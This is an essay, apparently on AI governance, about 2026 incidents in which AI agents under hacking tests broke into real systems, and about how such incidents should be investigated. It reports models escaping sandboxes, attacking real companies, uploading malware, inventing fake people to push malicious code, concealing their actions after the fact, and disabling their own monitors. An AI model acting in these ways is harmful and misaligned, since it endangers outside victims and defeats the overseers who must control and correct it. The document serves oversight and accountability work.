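There was already some evidence of the change. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, the week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, while the earlier notice had taken about four weeks. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary disclosures and would support a law making them mandatory.

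The Australian government's anger is the most likely reason for the faster notices. Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person, and the first new notice went to an Australian state. This also shows that a threat can work without a fine, since Australia was still asking whether anyone had broken the law. The longer search is harder to explain, because by October OpenAI itself wanted to know what else its agents had done, as did Alabama, California and Australia.

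OpenAI's new safeguards had mixed results. In August, OpenAI said staff should pause any activity that triggered one of the most severe alerts if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. On 20 September, an agent in training escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let training continue for another two hours. If that is right, OpenAI had become much better at noticing such escapes but was still slow to stop them, although it may not have classed this alert as one of the most severe.

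### The dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported that Korbak had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

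OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a letter, the researchers said they feared that how the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have been doing his job as he understood it and still have shared something with METR that OpenAI's rules didn't allow. Without seeing the messages and the rules, outsiders can't judge whether the rules were reasonable or whether OpenAI would have applied them the same way in a less awkward case.

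The effect on other employees is the same whoever was right. An invited investigator relies on staff to mention records it wouldn't know to ask for, and staff will be more cautious about doing so if they think they could lose their jobs over a mistake. In August the 15 attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. Alabama had also asked for the name of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety of a model test. The list would help investigators find witnesses, but some employees might not want to be on it.

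### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued on 16 November. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about the safety of its tests. He called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time he sued.

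If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of the incidents it reported to investigators. That suggests the wider search was fairly productive, and that OpenAI disclosed more to an official inquiry than it had under public pressure. However, the other incidents may have been too minor to announce, and nobody has yet tested the figures in court. It is also unclear how many of the 80 incidents OpenAI had found before investigators started asking.

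Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. OpenAI cited its published reports as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort". The objection has some force, because a developer that searched less thoroughly would have had fewer incidents to report.

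OpenAI's own disclosures have also been used as evidence against it. Alabama's subpoena quotes the company's first statement about the break-in. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that some of its agents could switch off the systems monitoring them. It also cites a research paper OpenAI published a month later on how hard capable models are to supervise. Coors's disclosure to Colorado about its brewery's emissions was similarly used against it.

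The financial penalty could be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations quite differently. California is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct and an order changing how OpenAI trains and tests its models. That order could cost the company far more than the penalty.

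The lesson other developers learn will depend on what the court punishes OpenAI for. If the penalty is mainly for having had 80 incidents, other developers' lawyers may advise them not to count their own too carefully. But if it is mainly for telling the public that its tests were safer than they were, the safest course is to look for incidents and publish the full count.

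## How Anthropic, Meta, Google and a government tester responded to the same news

Every AI developer could read OpenAI's statement when it appeared on 21 July. If a rival's accident is enough to make a company check itself, several developers should have started searching their own test records that week. Anthropic did, but Meta and Google heard about their models' break-ins from Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected an incident through its own security alarms.

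| Organisation | How it found out | When it found out (2026) | When the public learned (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three cases | Searched its own records | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Came across missed records while preparing files for METR | August | 9 September |
| AISI | Security monitoring raised an alarm | 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it | Late July | 5 August |
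| Google | Irregular told it | Late July | 18 September |

Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them, and AISI took seven days. Google said nothing in public for at least seven weeks.

### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic began reading its test transcripts on Thursday 23 July. The same day, staff found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it told Irregular about them and contacted the three companies whose systems Claude had broken into.

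All three incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public library of Python code, and 15 outside computers installed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

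Anthropic's search found a different failure from the one that had prompted it. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test, whereas Claude used a connection that was open by mistake. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that companies will fix the wrong things if they treat the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one problem. Anthropic avoided this mistake in its search by looking for any sign that Claude had reached the internet. It would have found nothing if it had only checked whether Claude had broken out the way OpenAI's models did.

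The break-ins were also rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. It doesn't give the sample size, but a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs. Anthropic was therefore unlikely to find the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to review every transcript.

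### The wider search and METR's access

The first search had missed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

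Finding the four incidents again is only mildly reassuring, because the people who designed the scan already knew about them. Anthropic also tested new monitoring software on the incidents and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. The wider search did catch that case, but Claude could have made the same mistake when reviewing an incident that nobody knew about. A scan for internet access would also not find a model misbehaving entirely inside Anthropic's own systems.

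Still, the gap in the first search came to light before METR had investigated anything, because Anthropic's staff had to gather transcripts for outsiders to read. This is the clearest example from that summer of how expecting an outside reader can make a company search more thoroughly. METR had no power to demand the files. It had published a proposal on 28 July for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, but Anthropic's search was already five days old, so the proposal can't have started it. The proposal may have influenced the invitation, as may OpenAI's decision to let METR in on 29 July.

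Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its July report was therefore too lenient on the models. The report also did not cover one incident, although the company had been frank about most of the facts.

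METR's agreement with Anthropic looks better than the one it had with OpenAI, because METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary.

If the agreement's initial eight weeks began when Anthropic announced it on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December. Its 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions to that report limited how precisely METR could present its estimates. Similar redactions to the incident report could matter more, since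 the public currently has only Anthropic's own account of how well it searched.

### How the news reached Meta and Google

According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular, a supplier to several developers, knew that the connection was open until Anthropic's own search revealed it. This does not fit the explanation that Irregular knew about the fault all along and tipped the developers off. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an August post by Irregular, says that the company disabled the test and reviewed its logs after working with one customer on the problem, and that it had told the other developers concerned by the end of July.

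One developer's search exposed the failures at Meta and Google, so their disclosures are not independent evidence that developers looked for their own failures after OpenAI's statement. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its models had broken into a company during a test by Irregular. Counting the developers that reported incidents that summer would greatly overstate how many had audited themselves.

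Irregular had a reason to look for the fault, because its business depends on running safe tests, and a reason not to, because finding one would embarrass it in front of its most important customers. The fault was also hard to find. Irregular says that models left the test environment in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little help, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things and the software flags almost everything it does. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, was unimpressed by this explanation and said that monitoring such tests was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

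The August post did not give the number of incidents. Irregular argued that all the public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue and were not materially separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Irregular examined only one of Anthropic's three July cases in detail, and it was the only one that involved the fictional company with a real company's name.

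Irregular also said that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" before publishing. But Google did not comment publicly for at least another three weeks, and Irregular later said it had notified all relevant developers in late July. Irregular's two statements seem compatible only if it did not consider Google relevant in August. Readers of the August post would have had no reason to suspect that another developer had yet to come forward.

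### Two companies that waited for the press

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August as the press was reporting it. Anthropic had named Irregular in its report six days earlier, so journalists had an obvious reason to ask Irregular's other customers whether they had had similar incidents. Meta may have been preparing its own statement, but the timing offers little evidence that it disclosed the incident voluntarily.

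Google's case is better documented. During a test by Irregular in May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems. It guessed a password at one company, which shared its name with a fictional target. In two other runs, it found login details left in public code repositories. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

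Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports why Google had not disclosed the hacks. The company said that Gemini had done no damage and had disconnected when it discovered the mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find and report security flaws. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately".

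The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite people to test their systems, and these three had not. Gemini's restraint also doesn't explain why Google kept quiet when Anthropic did not, because Anthropic's research model also stopped when it identified its target as real, and Anthropic reported that case along with the others.

Google says it did inform the three companies and the federal authorities. It could hardly have expected all of them to keep the break-ins secret, so it probably wasn't trying very hard to hide them. More likely, it judged them too minor to announce, or thought that announcing them would do it more harm than staying silent. The Wall Street Journal's questions then led Google to talk about failures it already knew of, much as the researchers who found the German wiki had led OpenAI to do two weeks earlier.

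In TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google says that Irregular told it of the incidents in late July. Google and Meta may each have searched their own records after that, but neither had to search to learn of these break-ins. Their disclosures don't show whether either company would have searched on its own.

### The government tester

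AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off and the internet connection deliberately open. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

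The institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. The alarm came from general security monitoring, not a search of old records, so the team would probably have received it even if OpenAI had said nothing.

AISI did not close the internet connection after OpenAI's news, even though its job is to notice such risks. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It started auditing its past evaluations only after its own incident. But OpenAI's statement was only four days old when the behaviour began, and it described an escape from a sealed test. AISI had opened its connection on purpose, so its staff could reasonably have thought that the news was about a different problem.

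AISI published quickly and gave exact numbers, although it had no shares to sell or rivals to keep up with. This suggests that prompt disclosure doesn't need a commercial motive. However, AISI had to ask GitHub, which hosted the project, to help remove what the agents had left behind. The maintainer had also already seen the malicious code, so it would have been hard to keep the incident quiet for long.

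Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four incidents from its own tests, but AISI's records contained one. When somebody publicly challenged the code that Mythos 5 had submitted during AISI's test, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic later examined AISI's transcripts and had judged the behaviour severe by late October, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). A developer can search its own records carefully and still miss the worst thing its model has done if someone else ran the test.

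### Why Anthropic looked

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's search is still that OpenAI's accident made a similar one at Anthropic seem more likely. AISI's response is a reason for caution about this explanation, since it heard the same news and kept its connection open. The responses of Meta and Google neither support nor weaken it, because they had only about a week between OpenAI's statement and Irregular's call and may have been about to start their own searches.

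Fear of exposure explains less of the search. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The malicious package on PyPI did leave public traces, and *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a newsletter by a journalist who covered the incident, explains how outsiders identified it. Public records showed that a user had created the package on 18 July, that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes and that people had downloaded it 19 times that day. But Anthropic had already described the package in its report, and Hakan points out that the method works only for someone who knows roughly what to look for. Before 30 July, an outsider would have seen just another piece of malware on a site that regularly attracts it.

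After Anthropic named their shared supplier, Meta and Google were much more likely to be exposed. The risk of press coverage therefore explains the timing of their statements quite well, although the companies did not learn of the break-ins through the press.

Anthropic's coming share sale fits part of the pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, and both disclosed their first incidents within days of finding them, while Meta and Google already had public shareholders and waited for journalists. But this compares only two companies with two others, and OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also took about four weeks to tell the Australian government about its break-in there, even though its share sale was still to come.

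The law gave Anthropic little reason to search and some reason not to. In August, Mercer (2026) observed in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* that no law required a developer to review its past tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company must report an incident only once it knows about it, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive finding out can be. Mercer also describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own. This makes a break-in more costly for a company once somebody can prove it. Anthropic searched anyway, though a company that cared only about its legal exposure might well have chosen not to.

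The incidents would have been a poor way to show off the models' power, although Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators thought they might be a stunt to do that. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected pages, and Irregular said that most leading models could have broken into the company that shared its name with the fictional target. Anthropic also could have left its July account of its models' behaviour unchanged, but it published a less flattering one in September.

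Anthropic's decisions to pause work are some evidence of concern for safety, though such concern is hard to measure. The company halted its hacking tests on the first day of the search, before it had confirmed any break-in, and later paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. A pause slows a developer down in a close race, and no authority is known to have asked Anthropic for one. The company could also have been protecting itself, since a second break-in after the July report would have been very damaging.

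These motives are compatible. Even a company that cares about safety needs a reason to read 141,006 transcripts this week rather than next year, and OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic one. The threat of outside investigation was at most a background reason for Anthropic to start looking. It more clearly affected how thoroughly Anthropic looked once METR was due to read the files, and when Meta and Google spoke.

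### The developers missing from the comparison

Anthropic's search shows that a developer can audit itself on a large scale without a formal investigation. It can't show how common this is, because almost every organisation in the comparison was included after an incident there became public. xAI, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers are missing from the comparison, and their absence doesn't show whether they searched.

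METR, a tester, was the only organization in the comparison to report finding nothing. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, it said at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking anyone (METR, 2026). This appeared in a short note above a post about two attacks by outsiders on METR's own systems. METR has an unusual reason to publish such a result, since it asks developers to trust it with their most sensitive records. A developer that finds nothing has less to gain from saying so, because an announcement invites people to ask how thoroughly it searched.

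A clean result also means little unless the company says how many runs it searched. At the rate Anthropic found in July, a developer with 10,000 similar runs would have about a two-in-three chance of having no break-ins. Even a perfect search would then find nothing, although the developer's tests were as unsafe as Anthropic's.

Irregular could fill part of this gap without naming anyone. It could publish how many developers used the faulty tests, how many of them had a model that broke into a real system, and how many runs each developer had made. Outsiders could then tell how many of Irregular's customers had undisclosed break-ins. In August, Irregular declined to say whether there were any cases beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Google's case became public the following month.

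## Developer first or regulator first: the two designs compared

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic investigated themselves first because no American authority was ready to investigate them. They chose what to search, whom to invite and what to publish. A law could still let developers investigate first but add deadlines and a check on their work, which would resemble the International Criminal Court's complementarity rule. It could also have a regulator investigate first.

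### A complementarity procedure for AI

The procedure below applies the ICC's rule to AI developers. Most of the laws and bills described after it contain some part of the procedure, but none contains all of it.

It begins with an incident that the developer must report. The duty has to cover failures that hurt nobody, because when a model escapes a test and does no damage, that may only be luck. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and healthcare already collect near-misses as well as accidents. The developer notifies the outside body within, say, three days, warns any victim it can identify and stops deleting the relevant logs. Nobody can explain a complicated failure in three days, so the first notice can be short and partly wrong.

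If the three days start only when the developer understands what happened, a developer that investigates slowly gets more time. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to misbehaving agents on 27 June but did not connect the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, so the deadline could have been 30 June or 23 July, depending on which date started the clock. Starting it when staff first confirm that a model has done something unauthorised would remove most of this advantage, but the outside body would receive many trivial notices.

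By day 10 the developer states which models, dates and records it will examine and who will do the work. It reports its findings by day 45. The outside body then has until day 60 to test whether the audit was genuine.

A company that investigates itself can't meet the Rome Statute's standard of independence, but the outside body can still check who had the power to stop or edit the investigation, and whether anyone who approved the original test took part. It can also check whether outsiders can see the same records, whether the scope left out anything awkward for the developer, and whether the developer met its deadlines, published the facts and explained what it removed.

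OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would have done well on speed and publication, because OpenAI published a long technical report 37 days after making the link. It would have done badly on scope, because the company put off explaining why earlier warnings went unheeded. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) later asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. It also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee heard about the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that an inquiry that examines a model's behaviour but ignores managers' decisions risks giving the company a defence.

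Thoroughness is harder to test. Rereading a random sample of transcripts would not work for rare failures. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contained break-ins, so outsiders would have to reread about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six.

It would be quicker to plant fake break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the developer's search finds. If it finds all of 50 planted cases, outsiders can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of cases like them. Real failures may be harder to spot than invented ones, especially if the model hid them, so the people who write the fakes need to know how models hide failures. Some evaluators already do similar work. METR's *Updates* reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses.

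If the developer's investigation fails the test, the outside body takes over all or part of it. For example, it could accept the developer's account of how a model got out and investigate only the managers. The takeover should happen automatically on day 60 unless the outside body certifies the developer's work, because an agency that has to decide to intervene can keep postponing the decision, as the ICC's Prosecutor did with Colombia for 17 years.

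### What the law already provides

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The state's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of the year, met neither condition. Some agents disguised their commands, so it might have qualified as a case of models deceiving their developer to get around its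 controls. But such deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the break-in may not have triggered the state's reporting duty.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports but gives it no power to investigate them. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1m per violation. In the earlier model, a company audited itself only if an investigation would cost it at least about $117m, so this penalty would add very little to the threat.

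SB 53 does have one feature that suits a developer-first design. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that wrote the procedure above into its framework would therefore be legally required to follow it, though the same rule gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives the penalties as up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies,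 a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. California requires the same information, which is enough for a first notice but far too little for judging an investigation. New York's new oversight office can make rules, so it might be able to ask for more.

| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting | Who can act | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Attorney General, through the courts | Up to $1m per violation |
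| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | 72 hours | New state office and Attorney General | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | European Commission's AI Office | Up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 72 hours for evaluators who find an imminent risk | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Suspension of the model |

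The European Union comes closest to complementarity. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and fine them for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can therefore ask a developer for information before taking over, but it does not have to wait for the developer to finish its own investigation.

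Developers may fear other penalties from the AI Office more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more. Cruise's experience in California supports this. For now, Commission officials promise a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Chloé Touzet of the policy group SaferAI wanted the officials to use their new powers early, because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

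Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before telling the public. The Commission's power to fine them was about to take effect, which may have encouraged them to report early, but neither company would have wanted officials to learn of the incidents from journalists.

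It's unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The AI Office has asked both companies for information about them, but many specialists think the Act doesn't apply to tests of models before release, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepts that it doesn't apply during a test but argues that it does once a model gets out and affects the European market. If The Next Web is right that the relevant duties start only in August 2027, the companies would have a second ground for objecting.

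Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each large developer. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

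Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused harm on that scale. The draft bill sets its threshold by risk rather than past harm, but a developer that ran a sham investigation of a smaller break-in would still have little reason to fear a suspension. The developer would have to report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The draft would also override some state rules on incident reporting and outside audits, though Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

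The case for a high threshold is that shutting down a model harms everyone who relies on it. Anthropic has direct experience of this harm, because in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force it to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. But the threshold for taking over an investigation can be lower than the threshold for halting a model, since reading a developer's logs doesn't interrupt anyone else's work.

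The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, would let the government halt dangerous deployments, as The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. It would also count losing control of a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI has backed the bill's requirement for independent verification, according to Singh's *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026).

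### Investigators who do not punish

METR wants investigations that explain why a model misbehaved, whereas regulators usually investigate whether a company broke a rule. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's July 2026 proposal, in which developers would log all such incidents and independent researchers would lead investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth.

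The researchers would first establish which models were involved, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in the models' training. For example, some training runs may have rewarded similar behaviour, and the developer's planned fix might not address that. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

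Investigators have to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally they would also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A regulator with only subpoenaed transcripts could do little of this, so it would need the developer's computers and probably its engineers.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) deals with a similar problem after plane crashes. It brings in engineers from the manufacturer and the airline because they know the aircraft, but it leads the investigation itself, so the manufacturer doesn't control the findings. It keeps the companies' lawyers out. The NTSB can demand evidence but can't fine anybody, and American law bars people from using its reports in damages suits.

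The NTSB also has to keep some evidence private. The law bars it from releasing cockpit audio, but WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* describes how people recently used AI to reconstruct a recording from images the agency had published. AI investigators would face a harder version of this problem, since transcripts of a successful break-in could teach others how to repeat it.

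Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body of this kind for AI. They say that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the facts of the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's conduct. The body they propose could compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR.

A plane crash is hard to hide, but a developer may be the only one who knows that its model broke into something. An AI version of the NTSB would therefore depend on developers to search for incidents and report them. Someone else would have to punish those that didn't, because the NTSB cannot impose penalties itself.

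### Side by side

| | Developer investigates first | Regulator investigates first |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Staff know the records and can rerun the models | Legal power to demand records, but investigators must learn what exists |
| Speed | Can start the same day | Needs time to get access and specialists |
| Independence | Weak until outsiders check the work | Stronger, though officials may have political aims |
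| Public cost | Low if most investigations pass | High in every case |
| Candour of staff | They may fear their employer | They may fear prosecution |
| Legal privilege | Lawyers may run the inquiry to keep it confidential | The regulator can get the logs but not the legal advice |
| Risk of capture | Outsiders get used to approving | Officials come to depend on the company's experts |
| Response to bad faith | Slower, since the developer has the first turn | Can use compulsion from the start |

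A regulator that doesn't know what records exist has to ask for everything. In their August letter, the state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all materials "relating in any way" to earlier intrusions by its models and to any notes its models had left for future versions of themselves. Somebody then has to find and read it all. An engineer at OpenAI could probably answer the important questions much faster, if the company wanted them answered.

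Outside bodies can't rely on voluntary requests for a developer's records. Representative Casar's office asked OpenAI for logs in August and complained that the company's reply did not include them. An outside body that checks a developer's investigation therefore needs the same legal powers as a regulator that starts its own, even if it seldom uses them.

Staff may be afraid to speak under either design. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows the danger of relying on companies to police themselves. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns, but only if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believe that they are revealing a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It protects what they tell the Attorney General, federal authorities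 and certain people inside the company, but not what they tell an invited evaluator such as METR.

New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's AI Office runs a secure inbox where insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. A similar inbox would suit a developer-first design, because employees could warn the outside body that an investigation had left something out. A law could also extend protection to staff who report to approved evaluators.

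Legal privilege is a problem in both designs, but a bigger one when the developer investigates first. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can protect what employees tell the company's lawyers but doesn't protect the underlying facts. A regulator can therefore obtain the logs and question the engineers itself. But a developer that investigates first can put its lawyers in charge and later withhold their interview notes and analysis.

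A developer also has a reason to withhold privileged reports from a friendly regulator. Most federal appeals courts have held that once a company gives a privileged report to the government, it can no longer keep that report from private plaintiffs. The developer-first design would work better if the law required a factual report that was never privileged, and let a developer show the outside body its lawyers' work without losing privilege against everyone else.

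Capture is a risk wherever one side needs the other's goodwill. Evaluators want to be invited back, and officials who rarely see the records themselves may start trusting whoever summarises them. A regulator that leads every investigation sees more for itself but still needs the developer's engineers to explain what it sees. Neither design removes the risk, but outsiders have less reason to please a developer that can't choose or dismiss them.

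### One break-in, two developers

Suppose a model under test uses a stolen password to enter a payroll company's network. An alarm alerts the developer on day 0, and nobody outside the developer knows. The following figures are invented. A regulator needs 120 days to investigate if the developer cooperates and 150 days if the developer contests every request. The developer-first procedure takes 60 days, including the outside check.

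When a cooperative developer investigates first, it notifies the outside body and the payroll company on day 3. Its day 10 plan covers similar tests from the past year, and on day 25 it finds a second break-in, at a hospital. It reports on day 45. Its search also finds the planted cases, and the outside body certifies the work on day 60.

If the regulator goes first, the same developer sends the same notices and repairs the fault just as quickly. But its lawyers review every document before it is sent, and its engineers wait for the regulator's questions before searching old tests. The hospital break-in is discovered around day 90, so the hospital's stolen passwords may keep working for two more months.

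A developer that goes first and stalls sends a vague notice, examines only the run that set off the alarm and blames a badly configured server. Its work fails the test on day 60 because nobody searched the older records where the outsiders had planted their cases. The regulator then takes over and finishes on day 210, 60 days later than if it had gone first. By then, some witnesses may have left, as two remote operators did at Cruise.

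The developer-first design is 60 days faster than the regulator-first design when the developer cooperates and 60 days slower when it stalls. On these numbers, it is faster on average only if more than half of developers cooperate.

A strict early check of the developer's plan matters more than a strict final deadline. If the outside body rejects a staller's narrow plan on day 10 and takes over, it finishes on day 160, a loss of only 10 days. The developer-first design is then faster if more than one developer in seven cooperates. But a clever staller will write a good plan and carry it out badly. If half of the stallers get past day 10 that way, the share of developers that must cooperate rises to about 37%.

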